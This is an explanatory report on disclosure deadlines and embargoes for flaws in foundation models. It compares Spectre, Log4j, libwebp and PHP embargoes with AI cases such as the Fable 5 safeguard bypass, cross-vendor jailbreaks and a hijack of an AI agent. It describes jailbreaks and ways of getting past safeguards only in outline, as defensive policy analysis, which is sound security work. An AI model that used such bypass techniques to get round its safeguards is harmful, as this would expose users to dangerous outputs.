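# Setting disclosure deadlines for flaws in foundation models that many deployers depend on

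## What an embargo is and who stands between a model and its users

In computer security, an embargo is an agreed period during which a few parties know about a flaw and keep it from the public. It is part of coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Researchers and software companies have worked this way for decades. Coordinated disclosure is newer for foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which many other products run. It is also harder, because the organisation that can fix a flaw is often several steps removed from the people the flaw endangers.

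Suppose a researcher tells a developer, the organisation that trains a model, that a certain style of prompting defeats the model's safeguards. A lasting fix requires more training, which may take weeks or months. Hundreds of products already run on the model, and the companies behind them can only partly protect their users.

Something like this happened in June 2026, though without an embargo. Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Three days after the model's release, the US government learned of the bypass and imposed export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) publicly described the suspected bypass the same day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the repair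 was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspect ones. The classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that global access returned on 1 July. The underlying model had not fundamentally changed, according to Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed*. Anthropic had added a mitigation, a measure that makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing its cause.

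### The ordinary sequence of disclosure

The best-known guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has brokered disclosures between researchers and software makers since 1988. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the process roughly as follows. Someone finds a vulnerability and reports it to the vendor, the maker of the product. The vendor checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against other pending reports. It prepares and tests a remedy, ideally a patch. The vendor, the reporter or both publish an advisory that describes the problem and the remedy, and the organisations that run the product install the fix.

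An embargo covers the period between the report of a flaw and the public advisory. After publication, attackers can read the advisory and study the patch while many systems still run the old code. An embargo does not close this interval, which security people call the patch gap.

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, the last two steps can happen in reverse order. The developer changes the model, everyone who calls it gets the change at once, and an advisory may follow later or never. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that users of such a service cannot easily see which version they have, and that nobody can reproduce the problem after the repair. This makes it easy to fix a flaw quietly and hard for an outsider to prove that it existed. The ordinary sequence can still work for models. Cattell and colleagues cite researchers who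 found that ChatGPT would reveal some of its training data, told OpenAI privately, waited the customary 90 days and then published.

### What secrecy is for, and the case against it

CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles*, part of a protocol for cases with many participants, treat an embargo as an informal agreement among those participants, unlike a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which is a contract with penalties. Anyone may decline an embargo or leave one, and the usual consequence is that the others leave them out next time. The agreement needs an exact end date and time, and the parties must not use repeated extensions or a distant date to postpone publication indefinitely. They should also keep the group as small and the period as short as the problem allows, since each extra person and week makes a leak more likely. When the embargo ends, the participants may publish but don't have to.

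CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* formally describes how parties negotiate an embargo. One party proposes an end date, and the others accept or reject it. Anyone can propose a different date later, but the old one stands until the parties agree on a replacement. Because even a short embargo is usually better than none, a vendor that wants more time usually does better to accept the reporter's first offer and then ask for an extension than to negotiate without an embargo.

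The argument for secrecy is that if a researcher announces a flaw that has no remedy, attackers can use it immediately and defenders can do very little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, make this point about jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get round a model's safeguards. Posting a powerful jailbreak on social media lets malicious people extract dangerous information before the developer can block it. There is also some evidence that waiting helps with ordinary software. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged in 2022 that disclosure norms had in many cases shortened the time between discovery and repair.

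But users carry the risk for as long as the embargo lasts and don't know it. If a company knew that outsiders could talk its customer-service assistant into leaking records, it could cut off the assistant's access to them that afternoon. Secrecy also doesn't prevent someone else from finding the same flaw. Documented cases of independent discovery are relatively rare, as CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* acknowledges, but the best-known one is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in encryption software that much of the internet used.

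The other worry is that vendors will stall. CERT/CC tells people who report flaws that they need not wait indefinitely for a vendor that seems to be making no progress. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper sent the company then called xAI a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Some developers run reward programmes for such reports, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks bind participants with NDAs that have no end date. Anthropic's NDA covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. They would still let NDAs cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms once the developer has deployed a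 fix or a reasonable disclosure period has ended. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo.

Google argues that a disclosure programme doesn't suit jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. If that is right, there is no fix for an embargo to wait for, and it only keeps people uninformed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 episode partly supports them, since Anthropic had a working block within three weeks, but the block was aimed at one narrow technique and also affected harmless requests. It seems reasonable for an embargo to last until a mitigation is ready, but it is much less clear that it can last until a root fix, one that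 removes the cause.

### Vertical and horizontal supply chains

The discussion so far has involved only one vendor. When several organisations have to act, the structure of the supply chain matters, and CERT/CC distinguishes two types.

In a vertical supply chain, many products contain the same faulty component. One vendor writes the fix, and everyone between that vendor and the user has to adopt it. In CERT/CC's example of an Android phone, the developer of a software library fixes a flaw in it, Google brings the fix into Android, the phone maker updates its own version of Android, and the network carrier tests the result before the phone's owner gets it. Each step lowers the chance that the fix arrives promptly, or at all.

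In a horizontal supply chain, several makers have the same weakness in products they built separately, perhaps because they all followed the same faulty specification. Each maker has to write its own patch. CERT/CC ranks a 2002 horizontal case, in a protocol for managing network equipment, among the most complex it has ever coordinated. In another horizontal case, it identified more than 23,000 Android apps with similar errors and dealt with thousands of vendors. Horizontal cases are rarer than vertical ones, and they often include a vertical chain below each maker. Spectre, the 2018 flaw in processors from several manufacturers, was both horizontal and vertical, while the 2021 flaw in the Log4j logging library was mostly vertical.

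Both shapes lead to disputes about timing. If vendor A finishes its fix first, waiting for vendor B leaves A's customers exposed, while releasing early puts B's customers at greater risk. CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* offers no single right answer. It advises reminding the impatient party that there will be other cases, and that a vendor which keeps releasing early will probably hear about the next flaw late. In a vertical chain, an originator that announces its patch as soon as it is ready can leave users of downstream products worse off. CERT/CC therefore intends an embargo to run until as many vendors as possible have had an adequate chance to produce a fix.

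A flaw in a foundation model can be vertical and horizontal at once. In the spring of 2025 CERT/CC handled two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and others. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists notices to seven companies. CERT/CC notified five of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days and X 17. The case was horizontal because each company had to change its own service.

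The vertical part is harder to see in the record. CERT/CC names Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built largely on OpenAI's models, among the affected services, but the list of notices has no entry for Microsoft or for any other company that built on these models or served them to customers. Their suppliers may have warned them; otherwise, they learned about the problem when everyone else did.

### Who can change what

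CERT/CC's guide describes five main roles: finder, reporter, vendor, deployer and coordinator. For a foundation model, the vendor's role can be split between one organisation that trains the model, another that serves it and a third that adapts it. The table lists the parties and what each can do.

| Party | What it can change | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model itself, the safeguards around it, and the versions on offer | Copies of the model that others have downloaded, and the products that others build |
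| Host, a cloud service or platform that serves a developer's model | The models and versions it offers, its own filters, and customers' access | The cause of the flaw, unless the developer supplies a corrected model |
| Deployer, which builds a product or service on someone else's model | Its instructions to the model, its filters, the data and tools the model can use, and the choice of model | The model's training |
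| Maker of a fine-tuned derivative, a model adapted by further training | Its own copy | The original model and everyone else's copies |
| User | What they type in, and whether they use the product | Anything inside the product |
| Reporter | What they publish, and when | The model and the products |
| Coordinator, a neutral body that runs a disclosure among many parties | Who hears about the flaw, and when | The model and the products |

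One organisation can fill several of these rows. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass, and Amazon's cloud service, AWS, is one of the model's hosts. Access through hosts can also lag behind access through the developer. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on its own services, it still had to re-enable the model separately on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

Companies that train their own variants of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, are in the most awkward position. They are downstream of the developer but must also produce a fix themselves. They generally can't just install a corrected version, as users of a software library usually can. They must either repeat their training on the developer's corrected model or try to train the flaw out of the copy they have.

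Deployers can act fastest, but their measures are the crudest. A deployer can take a tool away from the model or switch a feature off within hours if someone tells it there is a reason to, but information flows poorly. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI problems. They found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might share the weakness, so reporters have to tell each company separately. Reports also often lack detail about how the model reached the user. Claude, for instance, is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that they need to know which route a report concerns, but most forms collect only the model's name.

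Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form, to send one report to many recipients, including CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, CERT/CC specialists review reports that arrive this way and, where they see cause, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. Integrators, the companies that build a model into something else, are the parties missing from the list of notices in 2025.

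### Flaws and vulnerabilities

Writers on AI increasingly prefer the broader word "flaw" to software security's "vulnerability", and the choice of term affects when an embargo can start and when it can sensibly end.

Cattell and colleagues define a vulnerability as a weakness in software, hardware or a service that someone can exploit, to the detriment of confidentiality, integrity or availability. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour that falls outside the intent and scope set by the model's makers. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw more broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not the policy is written down. They use "incident" only for an event that has already done harm.

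The same behaviour can be a flaw under one definition and not under the other. Cattell and colleagues would judge a report against the developer's own documentation, so the same output might count as a flaw in a finished chatbot but not in a model released for others to adapt. Under the broader definition, a developer cannot stop a problem from counting as a flaw by promising less. That suits deployers, whose own rules may be stricter than the developer's. A company that sells a homework assistant for children, for example, will object to many things that the developer considers normal.

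The most immediate consequence is that many flaws never get a disclosure deadline. A deadline normally counts from a report to a vendor, and the vendor has to accept responsibility for the issue. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for disclosure. Of the policies that did address AI, 90% covered model extraction (copying a model by querying it), but only 27% covered jailbreaks and 17% covered hallucination (confidently inventing false statements). In the 2025 jailbreak case, for example, DeepSeek was the only one of the seven companies to supply a statement, and it replied that it regarded the matter as a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture.

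Confirming a flaw can also take longer than confirming a vulnerability. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so a single bad answer proves little, and a report may need to include a fair sample of outputs before the vendor can tell a pattern from ordinary error. The vendor may then spend time arguing about statistics instead of working on a patch. Cattell and colleagues want an independent panel to settle such disputes, so that the vendor doesn't make the final decision on whether the flaw exists.

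Traditional software vulnerabilities have clear remedies, but it is harder to say when a flaw in a model has been fixed. Cattell and colleagues write that the remedy may be retraining, a change of architecture or even a new definition of what the model is for, and that there is no sharp line between an exploited and an unexploited state. Anthropic's classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but not all. A flaw can also return in the next version, so Cattell and colleagues recommend that vendors keep the evidence and retest periodically. An embargo that lasts "until the fix" is therefore badly defined for a model. The parties need a calendar date or a measurable level of protection agreed in advance, and preferably both.

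Some flaws shouldn't have an embargo at all. The FLARE-AI form includes an early question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and the answer largely determines whether secrecy helps anyone. Publishing a jailbreak that yields weapons advice helps attackers. But when a model gives worse medical answers to one group of patients, there is no attacker to hide the flaw from, and clinics that rely on the model won't know to check its answers until the flaw is disclosed.

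## How the embargoes on Spectre, Log4j and other shared flaws ran

Most of the public record on multi-company embargoes comes from ordinary hardware and software. In each of the four cases below, a flaw in one shared component or design put a very large number of products at risk, and their makers depended on someone else for at least part of the fix. The table shows the number of days from the first report to publication.

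| Case | First report | Publication | Days | What prompted publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre and Meltdown | 1 June 2017 | 3 January 2018 | 216 | Press reports, six days before the agreed date |
| Log4j | 24 November 2021 | 9 December 2021 | 15 | Someone posted working attack code just before the fix came out |
| libwebp | 6 September 2023 | 11 September 2023 | 5 | An update to the Chrome browser |
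| PHP | 11 August 2026 | 21 October 2026 | 71 | A leak, two days before the agreed date |

### Spectre and Meltdown, 2017 to 2018

Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and working ahead. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces that another program can detect. Two attacks that exploit this design became public together in January 2018. Meltdown, which mainly affected Intel chips, let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory. Spectre, which affected Intel, AMD and Arm chips, made other programs leak their own data. Cloud companies had particular reason to worry because their customers share machines.

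Jann Horn, of Google's Project Zero vulnerability research team, reported the problem to the three chip makers on 1 June 2017, according to his *Reading privileged memory with a side-channel* (2018). Project Zero's usual 90-day limit would have run out at the end of August. AMD later told Congress that Google had extended it twice, first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) still lists the case among the team's rare exceptions. No single patch could fix the flaw, so chip makers had to write new microcode, the low-level instructions they can update after a chip is sold. The makers of operating systems, browsers and programming tools had to change their own software, and cloud companies had to restart enormous numbers of machines.

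Other people found the same flaws while the embargo was running. In July 2017 the researcher Anders Fogh published an unsuccessful attempt at an attack very like Meltdown. By December, researchers at Graz University of Technology and at the German company Cyberus Technology had made the attack work, and the cryptographer Paul Kocher and several collaborators had discovered Spectre. They all reported the flaws privately, and the flaws stayed secret only because they chose to do so.

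Work on the repair exposed the secret. Linux developers work in public, and in late 2017 they began to adopt a change that separated the operating system's memory more strictly from that of ordinary programs. The Graz group had published the idea earlier that year as a defence against a lesser problem. Outsiders wondered why the developers were moving unusually fast on a change that slowed computers down. On 26 December an AMD engineer publicly asked them to exempt AMD's chips and explained which kind of memory access those chips prevented, which strongly hinted at what was wrong with Intel's. The news site The Register reported a serious Intel flaw on 2 January. The next day a researcher in Amsterdam announced that he had reproduced it, and Google and the other discoverers published their findings.

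Companies outside the embargo therefore could not prepare before publication, and even some of those inside it had to rush. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple had known for months, but smaller cloud providers had not, and several of them, including Packet, OVH and Scaleway, set up a shared chat channel to pool what they could find out. DigitalOcean complained that Intel's strict embargo had made it harder to understand the risk. The developers of FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers and network equipment, heard in late December and released their Meltdown patch on 14 March 2018, ten weeks after publication. The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman later said that Intel had briefed the Linux companies SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical separately and had stopped them from talking to each other. Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux that many servers use, had to catch up afterwards.

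The embargo also excluded government bodies. US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, learned of the flaws from the public announcement. CERT/CC, which also had no warning, first advised replacing the processor but soon changed its advice to installing updates.

On 24 January 2018 leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the chief executives of Amazon, AMD, Apple, Arm, Google, Intel and Microsoft to ask who had proposed the embargo, when the companies had told US-CERT and CERT/CC, and whether anyone had considered the effect on critical infrastructure. Google replied that it left the decision about informing governments to the chip makers. Intel replied that it had seen no indication that attackers had used the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had given early notice to customers including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. An Intel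 spokesman told the paper that the company had planned to brief the US government, but the flaws became public early, before it had done so. At a Senate hearing in July 2018, senators objected that Chinese firms had known before American officials did.

In the chip makers' defence, they told the companies that could build and test a repair, and every additional party raised the risk of a leak. But the absence of known attacks was a weak reason to keep defenders out, because these attacks leave almost no trace in ordinary logs, as the discoverers noted on their website about the flaws. A plan to brief the government in the last few days would also work only if the disclosure date held.

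Despite seven months of preparation, some of the fixes failed. Microsoft paused its update for certain older AMD computers that would no longer start, and withheld it from machines whose antivirus software might clash with it. On 22 January 2018 Intel asked customers to stop installing its new microcode, which was making some computers restart unexpectedly. Within days Microsoft issued an emergency update to switch off the Spectre protection that relied on the microcode. Secrecy probably contributed to these failures, since it limits how many people and machines can test a patch.

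The patches that did work slowed computers down. Terry Myerson, then head of Windows at Microsoft, wrote on 9 January that most people with recent computers would not notice the slowdown, that some users of older ones would, and that servers doing a lot of reading and writing would slow down more. He advised server operators to weigh security against performance for each machine. The large cloud companies had had months to do this, while everyone else had to decide in the first week.

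The flaws came from a basic technique of processor design, so researchers kept finding related ones. Another variant appeared in May 2018, Foreshadow in August 2018 and a further family of attacks in May 2019. Daniel Moghimi reported yet another, Downfall, to Intel in August 2022 and kept it secret until August 2023. Fixing the underlying cause required new generations of chips, and no embargo could have lasted that long. The companies had to aim for the date when tolerable mitigations would be ready, as developers will probably have to do for many model flaws. The companies got nearly all the time they had asked for in 2017, and the early break in the embargo did the most harm to organisations that had been given no time to prepare.

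### Log4j, 2021

Log4j is a free software library that Java programs use to keep records of what they do. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. In 2013 they added a feature that let the library look up information elsewhere while writing a log entry. The feature unintentionally allowed an outsider who could get a certain kind of text into the log to make the program fetch and run code of their choosing. Getting text into a log is often easy, since programs log things like usernames and search terms.

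Chen Zhaojun, an engineer on Alibaba's cloud security team, reported the Log4j flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. The Chinese authorities, whose rules require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, later penalised Alibaba's cloud business. But the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event*, published in July 2022 by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, found that Chen had followed accepted disclosure practice.

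Apache's maintainers also work in public. Their repair was visible in the project's code by 30 November, about ten days before they released it. Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for many sites, later searched its records and found an attempt to exploit the flaw on 1 December. Cisco's researchers found activity from 2 December. The dates are consistent with someone having worked out the flaw from the public repair, but they don't prove it. A 2016 conference talk had already described the general type of attack, so an attacker could have found this instance independently.

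According to Bloomberg, the Alibaba team wrote to Apache again on 8 December to warn that people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese messaging service WeChat and to urge the maintainers to hurry. Working attack code appeared on Twitter and GitHub on 9 December. Apache released the repaired version, 2.15.0, on 10 December, and by then attackers were scanning the internet for vulnerable systems.

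The first fix left the flaw exploitable in some configurations, so Apache released version 2.16.0 within four days. It first rated the remaining weakness as minor, then raised the rating to critical after researchers showed what it allowed. A third release, about a week after the first, stopped an attack that could crash programs, and a fourth in the last days of December fixed a less serious problem. A company that updated on 10 December and applied every later fix had to update three more times before the new year.

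Many deployers also had to find out first whether they used Log4j at all, which was harder than updating it. Wetter and Ringland of Google counted over 17,000 affected packages, about 4% of the total, in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java software (*Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability*, 2021). Most of these packages used Log4j only through other packages, often several layers down, and each layer might have to update before the next one could.

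The review board heard from about 80 organisations and found that few could say where the library was in their systems. One federal cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response. The board called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It found that attackers had exploited Log4j less than many experts had predicted, but warned that nobody could measure this reliably because organisations did not have to report attacks. It thought a security review in 2013 might have caught the flaw before the feature was released.

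Some systems stayed unpatched long after the Log4j flaw was disclosed. On 17 December, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to find affected systems and patch or disconnect them by 23 December. CISA later disclosed that hackers it linked to the Iranian government had entered one agency's network through an unpatched server as early as February 2022. Two years after the flaw was disclosed, the code-testing company Veracode found that 2.8% of the applications it examined still ran a version of Log4j that contained it.

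A longer embargo would have done little to shorten the delay in fixing Log4j. Apache gives the software away and has no list of its users, so it could not have warned every deployer in advance, and repairing the code in public disclosed the flaw. Apache could have saved some days by preparing the change privately and publishing the code and the release together. Most of the delay after that occurred because deployers had no inventory of their software, and an inventory is only ready in time if the deployer makes it before anyone reports a flaw.

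### libwebp, 2023

WebP is an image format that Google developed, and libwebp is the free library that most programs use to display it. Browsers include libwebp, as do many desktop applications and web servers.

On 7 September 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that attackers had used iPhone flaws to deliver Pegasus, a commercial spyware product, to an employee of a civil society organisation in Washington. Apple released repairs the same day. On 6 September, Apple's security engineers and Citizen Lab had told Google about a flaw in the handling of WebP images. Google repaired the WebP library's public code on 7 September and released a new version of Chrome on 11 September, warning that attackers were already using the flaw. Five days was a sensible embargo for a flaw already in use. Mozilla updated Firefox on 12 September.

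The trouble came from how the flaw was labelled. Security teams track vulnerabilities by CVE identifiers, which refer to entries in a shared public catalogue that name the affected products. Google's entry, CVE-2023-4863, described a flaw in Chrome. On 13 September, CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities under the name of Chromium, the open-source code on which Chrome runs. Apple's entry for its own fix named an Apple component. A company that looked up these entries would have concluded that it needed to update only its browsers and iPhones.

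Automated scanners also treated the flaw as a browser problem, because they match catalogue entries against installed software. A web server that used libwebp to resize customers' photographs but had no browser installed would pass. The security company Rezilion pointed out that the library was also in ready-made software packages downloaded billions of times. Many desktop applications, including Slack, Signal and 1Password, were exposed through Electron, a toolkit that puts a copy of Chrome's engine inside each application.

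By 21 September Ben Hawkes, a former head of Project Zero, had traced the Chrome fix to the libwebp library and argued in *The WebP 0day* that Apple's flaw was very likely the same one. Dan Goodin reported in Ars Technica the same day that Apple's and Google's incomplete disclosures had left defenders with a large blind spot. On 25 September Google created a second CVE entry, CVE-2023-5129, which named libwebp and carried the maximum severity score of 10. The entry was removed two days later as a duplicate, and the original now names libwebp too. Microsoft listed its fixes for Teams and Skype on 2 October, three weeks after the Chrome update.

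Disclosure came 14 days late for anyone relying on the catalogue. The repaired code was public throughout, so an attacker who read it could work out that other products were vulnerable, while the people who ran those products had no reason to look. There is little public evidence of attacks on other products during those weeks, and the main harm seems to have been lost time. Google maintained both the library and the browser, so it could have avoided this by naming both on 11 September. It might have needed to warn the library's largest users privately first, which would have been hard in five days, but even an unprepared deployer can do more if it knows which software is flawed.

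### PHP, 2026

About 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known use PHP, according to figures cited in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). In October 2026, PHP's maintainers fixed two related flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. Both were in the parts of PHP that manage memory and handle errors, which nearly every web request uses.

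The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that a developer noticed the first signs of the more serious flaw, a memory problem, in 2024 while fixing something that an outside audit had found. Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team drafted several fixes, but one kind would have broken existing programs, another might have made servers easier to crash, and another required changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The team worked by consensus and couldn't choose, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this a "structural failure" and says that the team is moving towards majority decisions. The lack of a deadline from an outside reporter may also have contributed to the delay, since PHP's own developer had found the problem.

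On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began to audit PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used open-source software. On 11 August it reported a working attack with the same cause as the problem from 2024, and the repair became the Foundation's top security priority. Calif had used the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's post *Patch the Planet*, published on the day of the release.

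According to the PHP Foundation's account, OpenAI independently reported the same cause on the same day, and a report from the cloud security company Wiz followed on 24 August, 13 days after the first report. Wiz's discovery is better evidence of how easily others could find the flaws, because Calif was working in OpenAI's own programme.

A third company, Chainguard, which sells hardened builds of open-source software, found one of the flaws even faster. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) summarises a post about it by the company's chief executive, Dan Lorenc. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night the company found the issue with its own tools and a leading AI model, using a basic prompt. The hint about where to look must have helped, but a typical leak reveals about as much.

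The repair was slow because it was large. Alexandre Daubois, a member of the PHP security team, gives the dates in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026). The team opened a formal advisory on 27 August, had a proposed fix on 25 September, 45 days after Calif's report, and finished it on 18 October. PHP had always been able to abandon a request the moment it ran out of memory, even halfway through preparing some data. The new version finishes what it is doing before reporting the error. This required revisiting an assumption made throughout the code and changing 390 files.

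While the maintainers worked on the fix, others prepared to defend websites that would not install it immediately. OpenAI names Wiz and Cloudflare among the partners that helped prepare protections before disclosure. These typically include filters that block malicious requests before they reach the website (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). The group also brought in the White House, CISA and foreign governments before publication, which the chip makers had failed to do in 2017.

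Filters can temporarily protect a website whose owner is slow to update, but they cannot replace the update. Calif also suggested some changes to PHP's settings. Decipher's *Critical PHP Flaws Disclosed, Patches Out Now* (2026) quotes it as calling them "temporary, partial mitigations". One of them removed PHP's memory limit, which raised the risk that a server would run out of memory.

The PHP embargo was due to end at 11 am Eastern time on Thursday 22 October. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two CVE identifiers began to circulate online at around 15:00 UTC on Tuesday, along with a wrong release time and an inflated severity score. One source was a post on the forum Hacker News, whose author later said they had not known about any restriction (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). The security company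 watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP announced that it would release the fix a day early, at 14:00 UTC on Wednesday, and that it might do so sooner if details or evidence of active exploitation emerged. It did not release the fix at once because the distributors who package PHP for different systems had not finished, so many users would have had no easy way to update.

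Two more embargo breaches followed within hours. At about 20:00 UTC on Tuesday, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies had already spread. At 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, Chainguard published repaired builds of PHP, more than six hours before everybody else.

Lorenc said Chainguard released early because it had found the flaw and built an attack with very little effort, much about the coming fixes was already public, and other security vendors in the group had reported seeing exploits in use. He added that the disclosure guidelines allow early release once there is evidence of exploitation, and that anyone could download the builds. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that there were no confirmed exploits, only probing and attempts. He said that close to 100 vendors had been working to the agreed date and that Chainguard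 had acted without communicating with the PHP team. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so an embargo that ends on reports of probing could never last.

Both accounts of the attacks may be right. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the release, and so before the leak. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts before the patches came out. These attempts may have failed, and some of the traffic may have come from defenders, since so many organisations were testing the flaw. But PHP described "active exploitation" in its own notice without explaining whether that included failed attempts. Chainguard's case is strongest on how easy the flaw was to discover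 and weakest on timing, because its customers gained about six hours, while anyone else could compare the repaired build with the old one before most websites had a fix.

The leak also spread bad advice. Daubois found that the most repeated stopgap applied to only one of the two flaws, and that none of the articles he had read mentioned the stopgap the official advisory listed first for the other. On the day of the release, according to InfoQ, operators were still working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to check that it had installed. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that Wednesday.

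The repairs continued for weeks. Another serious PHP flaw became public two days after the October release and was not fixed until 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That day's update covered seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). The maintainers had spent 68 of the 71 days of secrecy writing and finishing the October fix, which left distributors three days to package the final version. More time might have produced a better patch and a calmer release. But by the last week three separate groups had found at least one of the flaws, close to 100 vendors knew about them, and somebody may already have been trying to use them, so the secret probably would not have lasted much longer.

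## Working out what can be fixed, by whom and how soon

The parties to the PHP embargo waited for one repair, but a flaw in a model usually has several possible remedies. Some are ready the same day and others take months, and they protect different groups of users. The parties to an embargo need to know which remedy they are waiting for before they can agree on a date.

### Remedies that take hours or days

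If a developer can see who is exploiting a flaw, it can suspend their accounts. This is probably the quickest remedy, because the model doesn't have to change. Hosts can also suspend their customers, and deployers their users. But someone has to notice the misuse first, which requires records. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this has real drawbacks with customers. Suspension works less well when the abuser is using another company's product, because the developer may see only that company's account, and suspending it would cut off the product's other users. Suspension also leaves the flaw in place, so anyone who opens a new account can still exploit it.

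Developers, hosts and deployers can each switch off a feature or a whole model within their own service, which stops everyone from using it there at once. For example, Anthropic began removing access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, the same day it received the government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Its other models kept running, but customers had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Anthropic objected that one narrow potential jailbreak was a poor reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

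The shutdown may also have done little to hinder attackers. In one case, the reported bypass led Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone thinking of switching off a model should still first check whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

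Some attacks on AI products rely partly on ordinary software bugs, which a developer can often fix quickly. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got past the protections of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user. CAISI combined conventional software vulnerabilities with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day. Fixing the software can be enough to stop an attack like this, but the agent may still be easy to hijack in another way.

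Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, is also quick. The developer can do this for its own chatbot, and a deployer for its own product, without any training. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025, on the same day it concluded that an update had gone wrong. But a model doesn't always follow its instructions, and many jailbreaks work by getting it to ignore them. New wording can also alter the model's answers to unrelated requests.

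A filter on a model's inputs or outputs is harder to bypass with persuasive prompts, because it runs separately from the model. Developers, hosts and deployers can all add one. Anthropic took at most 18 days to produce its new classifier for Fable 5, from the order on 12 June to the announcement on 30 June. It spent part of that time reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, so the classifier itself may have taken less. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has since proposed to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

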